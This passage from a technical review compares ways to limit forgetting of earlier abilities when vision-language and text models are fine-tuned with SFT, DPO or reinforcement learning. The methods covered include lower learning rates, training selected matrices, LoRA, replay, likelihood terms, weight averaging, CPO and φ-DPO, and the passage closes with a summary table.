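To find out why, Li and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each ImageWikiQA question with the name of the object in the picture. The untuned model's accuracy fell from 53.3% to 42.1%, while the tuned model's fell from 43.0% to 5.6%. The tuned model usually chose the object's name, whatever the question was. It had learned a response that suits familiar pictures, even though it was trained with a low learning rate.

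Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*) tuned text-only models and also found that settings with similar target scores can cause very different losses. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B to call software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the target than the best-scoring settings but kept 9.27 points more on earlier abilities. The target test has only 97 examples, so the 1.03-point difference is about one question.

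They also repeated the experiment in which Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting from SFT, training Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. With gentler settings, SFT matched GRPO on MMLU and lost almost nothing on other tasks. So, at least on these tasks, a model can keep its earlier abilities without on-policy data. On-policy data may still make training less sensitive to the choice of settings. Joshi and colleagues found this for a method that trains on the model's own answers, but it also caused large losses when they chose its settings only by the score on the target task.

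*On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* (ICML 2026) reports a similar difference in VLMs. It compares SFT and GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL across learning rates and training times, using the small-image classification datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. GRPO consistently caused little forgetting. SFT at high learning rates improved accuracy on the training domain but caused catastrophic losses on others.

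The same paper also took the image encoders out of Qwen2-VL models tuned on spatial reasoning and retrained them. The encoder from the SFT model still did worse than the original encoder, while the one from the GRPO model did about as well. Some SFT damage may therefore lie in the encoder and persist through further training, unlike the losses that recovered when Zhu and colleagues trained on another skill.

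Neither VLM study includes a preference loss, and the best evidence on how the length of preference training matters comes from text-only work. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tuned OpenLLaMA-3B for helpfulness and harmlessness by repeatedly training it on whichever of its own answers a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. Stopping early would have limited all three losses, but the reward would have been lower.

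For VLMs, Zhang and colleagues suggest using the log-probabilities of held-out captions to decide when to stop CW-DPO. This takes little compute, but captions alone cannot show a loss on GQA. A developer could instead set a limit on the loss in earlier abilities and choose the run with the best target score within it, as Joshi and colleagues propose. This requires tests of the earlier abilities, but no change to the training data.

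DPO may cause smaller losses than SFT on the same data. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) trained VLMs on mixtures with a growing share of data unlike that of the previous stage. As the share rose from 0 to 80%, the average score after SFT fell from 62.2 to 53.2, while the score after DPO remained stable. At 80%, DPO scored 17.9 points higher than SFT on questions that depend most on the image. This result does not distinguish lost ability from a change in answer format, and SFT could affect format more than DPO does.

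### Choosing which weights to train

Zhu and colleagues compared different parts of the language model in supervised training. Each layer has an attention block, which combines information from different positions in the text and image, and a feed-forward block, which computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\phi(xW_{\mathrm{gate}})\odot xW_{\mathrm{up}}\big)$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate and up matrices detect patterns in the input. The down matrix writes the result back into the stream of vectors from which the model predicts the next token.

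| Weights trained | Gain on new skills, points | Change on held-out tests, points |
|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Gate and up matrices only | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Attention matrices only | +24.9 | −0.6 |

Training only the gate and up matrices kept almost all the learning and avoided most of the loss. These matrices make up two-thirds of each feed-forward block, so training fewer weights cannot fully explain the smaller loss.

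Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to a shift in the tokens the model tends to produce. After they trained the feed-forward blocks on counting, the model gave number tokens more probability even when describing a picture. Training the attention matrices hardly changed the probability of number tokens. Held-out scores fell along with the shift, and this pattern appeared across three model families. Training only the attention matrices might limit changes in output style under DPO, but the experiments did not include DPO.

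LoRA has a more mixed record. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) trained a Qwen VLM on one medical dataset and then on a second from another field of medicine. Performance on the first dataset fell by more than 50% with ordinary LoRA and by 5% with the paper's proposed method.

Qiu and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B using DPO with LoRA, and the model still lost 14 points on SEED-Bench. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that LoRA did help prevent forgetting in robot-control models trained by reinforcement learning, but only when combined with on-policy training and a large pretrained model.

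### Replaying earlier data

Replay mixes examples from earlier tasks into the new training data. In the two-weight example above, adding task B's gradient to the step improved both tasks, so replay should help whenever the old examples resemble the tasks at risk.

Li and colleagues used replay to counter the model's tendency to name the object, replacing half of the ImageNet training examples with other data. Flower classification examples helped little on ImageWikiQA, questions about text in images helped more, and the varied instructions in LLaVA-665K helped most. ImageNet accuracy stayed within about a point of the run without mixing. Raising the share of LLaVA-665K to 70% did not improve results further. The added data did not need to include ImageNet images, so variety in the questions seems to matter more than matching the images.

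Adding general instruction data to the training set does not protect every ability. *Bridging Coarse and Fine Recognition* (2026) tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 12,000 pictures of dog breeds and added 24,000 general questions from the same LLaVA collection. The model became much better at recognising dogs but significantly worse at recognising birds, flowers and ImageNet objects. The general questions did not prevent these losses, probably because few of them require naming a species.

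Replay also gives uneven results when a model is trained on a sequence of tasks. *φ-DPO* lists scores for seven earlier methods with and without replay on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Replay raised the final average for five of the seven when the tasks came from five subject domains, and ordinary LoRA rose from 53.0 to 60.6. It helped only three methods when the tasks were four different abilities, and ordinary LoRA fell from 36.4 to 35.4.

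Lin and colleagues tested replay under RLHF by adding up to four times as much pretraining text as preference data, but this did worse than weight averaging on two of three benchmarks. Even that much text was only about 0.01% of the pretraining set. It is hard to choose a small sample that covers everything worth keeping, and many developers do not have the original data. *Actions as Language* (2025), on turning VLMs into robot controllers, also notes that finding a good mixing ratio takes many training runs and real-world tests.

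### A likelihood term on the chosen answers

Replay addresses interference between tasks. An added likelihood term addresses likelihood displacement, by raising the probability of chosen answers directly:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\mu\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,m)$$

The constant $\mu$ sets the strength of the term. For a small step on one pair, the gradient formulas given earlier show that the chosen answer gains probability when

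$$\mu>\beta(1-a)\left(\frac{g_w\!\cdot g_l}{\|g_w\|^2}-1\right)$$

At the start of training with $\beta=0.1$, the factor $\beta(1-a)$ is 0.05. If $g_w\cdot g_l$ is 1.5 times $\|g_w\|^2$, any $\mu$ above 0.025 prevents displacement on the pair itself, so a weak term can be enough.

According to the survey by Yu and colleagues, MIA-DPO applies this term to the chosen answers, while HA-DPO applies it to a separate supervised dataset. Only the separate dataset can act as replay, because chosen image descriptions contain nothing about charts or arithmetic. The anchors in Yang and colleagues' OPA-DPO and in mDPO also cover only answers in the preference data.

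The term also brings back some of the risks of SFT. In the medical experiments by Kim and colleagues, adding it to one DPO variant turned a gain in report completeness into a loss, while adding it to another made the loss smaller. If displacement caused most off-target losses, the term should have helped more consistently. No experiment has measured its effect on a test like GQA.

### Averaging old and new weights

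A developer can also leave the training unchanged and mix the two models afterwards. If $\theta_0$ holds the weights before tuning and $\theta_1$ the weights after it, the averaged model has the weights

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta_1$$

A simple case shows why averaging two sets of weights can work. Suppose the old task's loss is lowest at $\theta_0$, the new task's loss is lowest at $\theta_1$, and each grows with the square of the distance from its lowest point. Moving halfway from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$ raises the old task's loss by only a quarter as much as moving all the way, but lowers the new task's loss by three-quarters as much. Real losses need not have this shape, and accuracy can change abruptly even when the loss changes smoothly.

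Lin and colleagues popularised averaging as a remedy for the "alignment tax", the loss of earlier abilities during RLHF. They compared it with early stopping, LoRA, penalties on weight changes and distillation, which penalises differences from the old model's outputs. All of these reduced the tax but also lowered the reward. For a given reward, averaging usually preserved the most ability. A refined version, which uses a different $\alpha$ for different groups of layers, did better and also worked with DPO and on Mistral-7B. The models tested handle only text and are now several years old.

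*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) adapted a text-only model to Wolof, then ran DPO on about 234,000 pairs, none of them in Wolof. It found that the best mixture of weights was one third each from the base, supervised and DPO models.

Zhu and colleagues tested weight averaging on VLMs that write text, after supervised training on new skills. Training only selected matrices balanced learning and retention as well as averaging did, or better, and did not require choosing $\alpha$ after each stage. *AdaDARE-γ* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces uniform averaging with a method that selects which tuned weights to add to a multimodal model. *MERGETUNE* (2026) trains the mixture itself, but for models that match images with text and do not write answers.

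Averaging model weights can weaken visual ability. *Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?* (2025) combined the weights of an original language model with those of versions tuned for images and video. On one multimodal measure, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 62.8 alone and 56.9 after plain averaging. Giving more influence to the weights that had changed most in tuning raised the score to 61.0. On a second measure, these three models scored within 1.4 points of each other.

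An averaged model can also fail on questions that one of its parents answered correctly. Harmon and colleagues merged two text-only models, Qwen2.5 Instruct and OpenThinker, in two proportions. In the better mixture, forgetting, corrected for guessing, was 3.6% of questions relative to Qwen2.5 Instruct and 6.6% relative to OpenThinker. A merged model's negative flips should therefore be counted directly. None of these studies averaged a VLM's weights from before and after DPO, although a developer with both checkpoints could do so without further training.

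### Continual Policy Optimization

Luo and colleagues designed Continual Policy Optimization (CPO) for a sequence of reinforcement learning tasks with checkable rewards. It limits changes to the weights that earlier tasks relied on, without storing any earlier data:

1. Train on the first task as usual.
2. Measure how far each weight moved during that task. In each weight matrix, mark a fixed fraction with the largest movements as protected.
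3. On the next task, add a penalty for moving protected weights away from their values at the end of the previous task.
4. After that task, add its own largest movers to the protected set and continue.

With $S$ as the set of protected weights and $\tilde\theta$ as the weights at the end of the previous task, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}|\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k|$$

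Suppose four weights move by 0.03, 0.001, 0.02 and 0.002 during training on the first task, and the method protects the half that moved most. Training on the second task can then change the second and fourth weights freely, but the method penalizes changes to the first and third.

The distance each weight moves serves as a substitute for its Fisher information on the old task and takes less compute to measure. Policy-gradient updates tend to be larger for weights with more Fisher information, so those weights should move further. The proof assumes that other influences on movement are similar across weights. Luo and colleagues tested this substitute with Qwen3-VL-4B, using GSPO without a penalty as the baseline.

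| Average accuracy over five tasks, % | Just after training on each | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| Penalty on randomly chosen weights | 69.2 | 56.2 |
| Squared penalty on the largest movers | 69.7 | 57.4 |
| CPO: absolute penalty on the largest movers | 69.7 | 67.3 |

CPO cut the loss from 14.1 points to 2.4 and reduced initial learning by only 0.3 points. Path-finding fell to 43.2% under GSPO but finished at 73.7% under CPO. Protecting randomly chosen weights barely helped, so it clearly matters which weights are protected.

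The weak result for the squared penalty is harder to interpret, because the Fisher argument leads to a squared penalty. For a weight that has moved by 0.0001, the slope of the squared penalty is 0.0002, compared with 1 for the absolute penalty. If both runs used the same $\lambda$, the squared penalty hardly restrained small changes. Comparing each penalty at its best $\lambda$ would be fairer.

CPO raised the average of the 11 external scores to 64.3, but its RealWorldQA score fell to 49.4. The other ten scores rose by about seven points on average, led by MathVista, which went from 56.9 to 73.9. GSPO had a much lower average but did less harm on RealWorldQA, scoring 59.9. CPO's protection of weights that mattered for the five trained tasks evidently did not preserve whatever RealWorldQA requires.

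CPO also protects no weights during the first task, so it does not help a developer who runs a single round of preference tuning on a finished VLM, though it could help from the second round onwards. The penalty depends only on the weights and could be added to a DPO loss, but Luo and colleagues did not test that combination.

### Using a preference loss to retain earlier tasks

*φ-DPO*, from February 2026, uses preference pairs to reduce the losses. At each stage, the chosen answer to a new question comes from the dataset, and a language model writes a plausible but flawed alternative as the rejected answer. People check the pairs. The paper calls the rejected answers "forgotten", although they are invented errors, not answers that the model being trained gave after forgetting something.

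The training loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,m)-(1-a)^\gamma\log a$$

where $a$ is the usual DPO preference probability, with the model from the previous stage as the reference. The first term is ordinary SFT. The factor $(1-a)^\gamma$ reduces the influence of pairs that the model already separates well, an aim it shares with DA-DPO. With $\gamma=2$, a pair at $a=0.5$ has about 60% of its gradient under plain DPO, and a pair at $a=0.9$ about 3%. The paper introduces the factor to stop common topics from dominating the updates.

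| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best earlier method | φ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLLM-CL, five subject domains: final average | 53.0 | 69.6 | 74.0 |
| MLLM-CL, five subject domains: backward transfer | −15.0 | −0.01 | −0.4 |
| MLLM-CL, four abilities: final average | 36.4 | 41.9 | 45.3 |
| MLLM-CL, four abilities: backward transfer | −6.5 | −0.02 | −0.3 |
| CoIN, eight question-answering tasks: final average | 47.3 | 62.8 | 68.9 |

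φ-DPO has the highest final averages, but the best earlier method on MLLM-CL, MR-LoRA, forgot slightly less. Much of φ-DPO's advantage over MR-LoRA comes from learning more at each stage. On the five domains, it averaged 74.3 just after training, compared with 69.6.

In the paper's ablation on the same domains, distillation finished at 69.2, plain DPO at 71.7 and φ-DPO at 74.0. Raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5 improved backward transfer from −2.7 to −0.3 but lowered the average just after training from 75.4 to 72.1. This is direct evidence that a larger $\beta$ can improve a VLM's retention but reduce its learning.

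The theoretical case is weaker. The paper proves a lower bound on the KL divergence between the old and new models:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta]\ \ge\ \frac{(\log 2-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}})^2}{C}$$

The paper interprets this bound as showing that a small DPO loss keeps the new model close to the old one, but the bound implies the opposite. An unchanged model has a loss of $\log 2$, and the further the loss falls below that, the further the model must have moved. A second bound in the paper says that the divergence is at most a constant times the loss. If the constants are fixed, the two bounds can't both hold as the loss approaches zero, because the first then requires a positive divergence and the second requires zero divergence.

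Comparisons with simpler methods also depend on the implementation. Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same five domains with a low learning rate and no replay, and their final scores average 66.9, below φ-DPO's 74.0. But ordinary LoRA averages only 28.5 in their table, compared with 53.0 in *φ-DPO*, so the two setups must differ in some important way. The main results in *φ-DPO* also cover only tasks in the training sequence, so they do not show whether the method protects abilities that no training stage targets.

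### The choices side by side

| Choice | Data needed | Evidence in VLMs | Evidence with preference losses | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate or fewer steps | Tests of earlier abilities, to choose the setting | Strong for SFT: a 33.6-point loss shrank to 1.5 | Text-only RLHF: losses grew as training continued | Slightly lower target score in SFT; lower reward in RLHF |
| Training selected matrices | None | Strong for SFT, in three model families | None | 1.3 to 6.9 points less learning |
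| LoRA | None | Mixed for SFT | A VLM tuned with LoRA and DPO still lost 14 points on SEED-Bench | Sometimes less learning |
| Replay | Examples from earlier tasks, or varied instructions | Mixed for SFT; depends on what the examples cover | Text-only RLHF: worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks | More computation; many runs to set the ratio |
| Likelihood term | Chosen answers, or a supervised dataset | Mixed results on medical reports | The same medical DPO runs; no test on GQA-type tasks | Can bring back losses from SFT |
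| Weight averaging | None for training; tests to choose the mixture | Some for SFT | Good for text-only RLHF and DPO | Lower reward; can weaken visual ability |
| CPO | None; keeps the previous weights and a list of protected ones | Strong on five trained tasks, with checkable rewards | None | No protection in the first round; RealWorldQA fell by 18.8 points |
| φ-DPO | New preference pairs for every task | Good on three benchmarks, for trained tasks only | Uses one itself, combined with SFT | Writing and checking pairs; settings need tuning |
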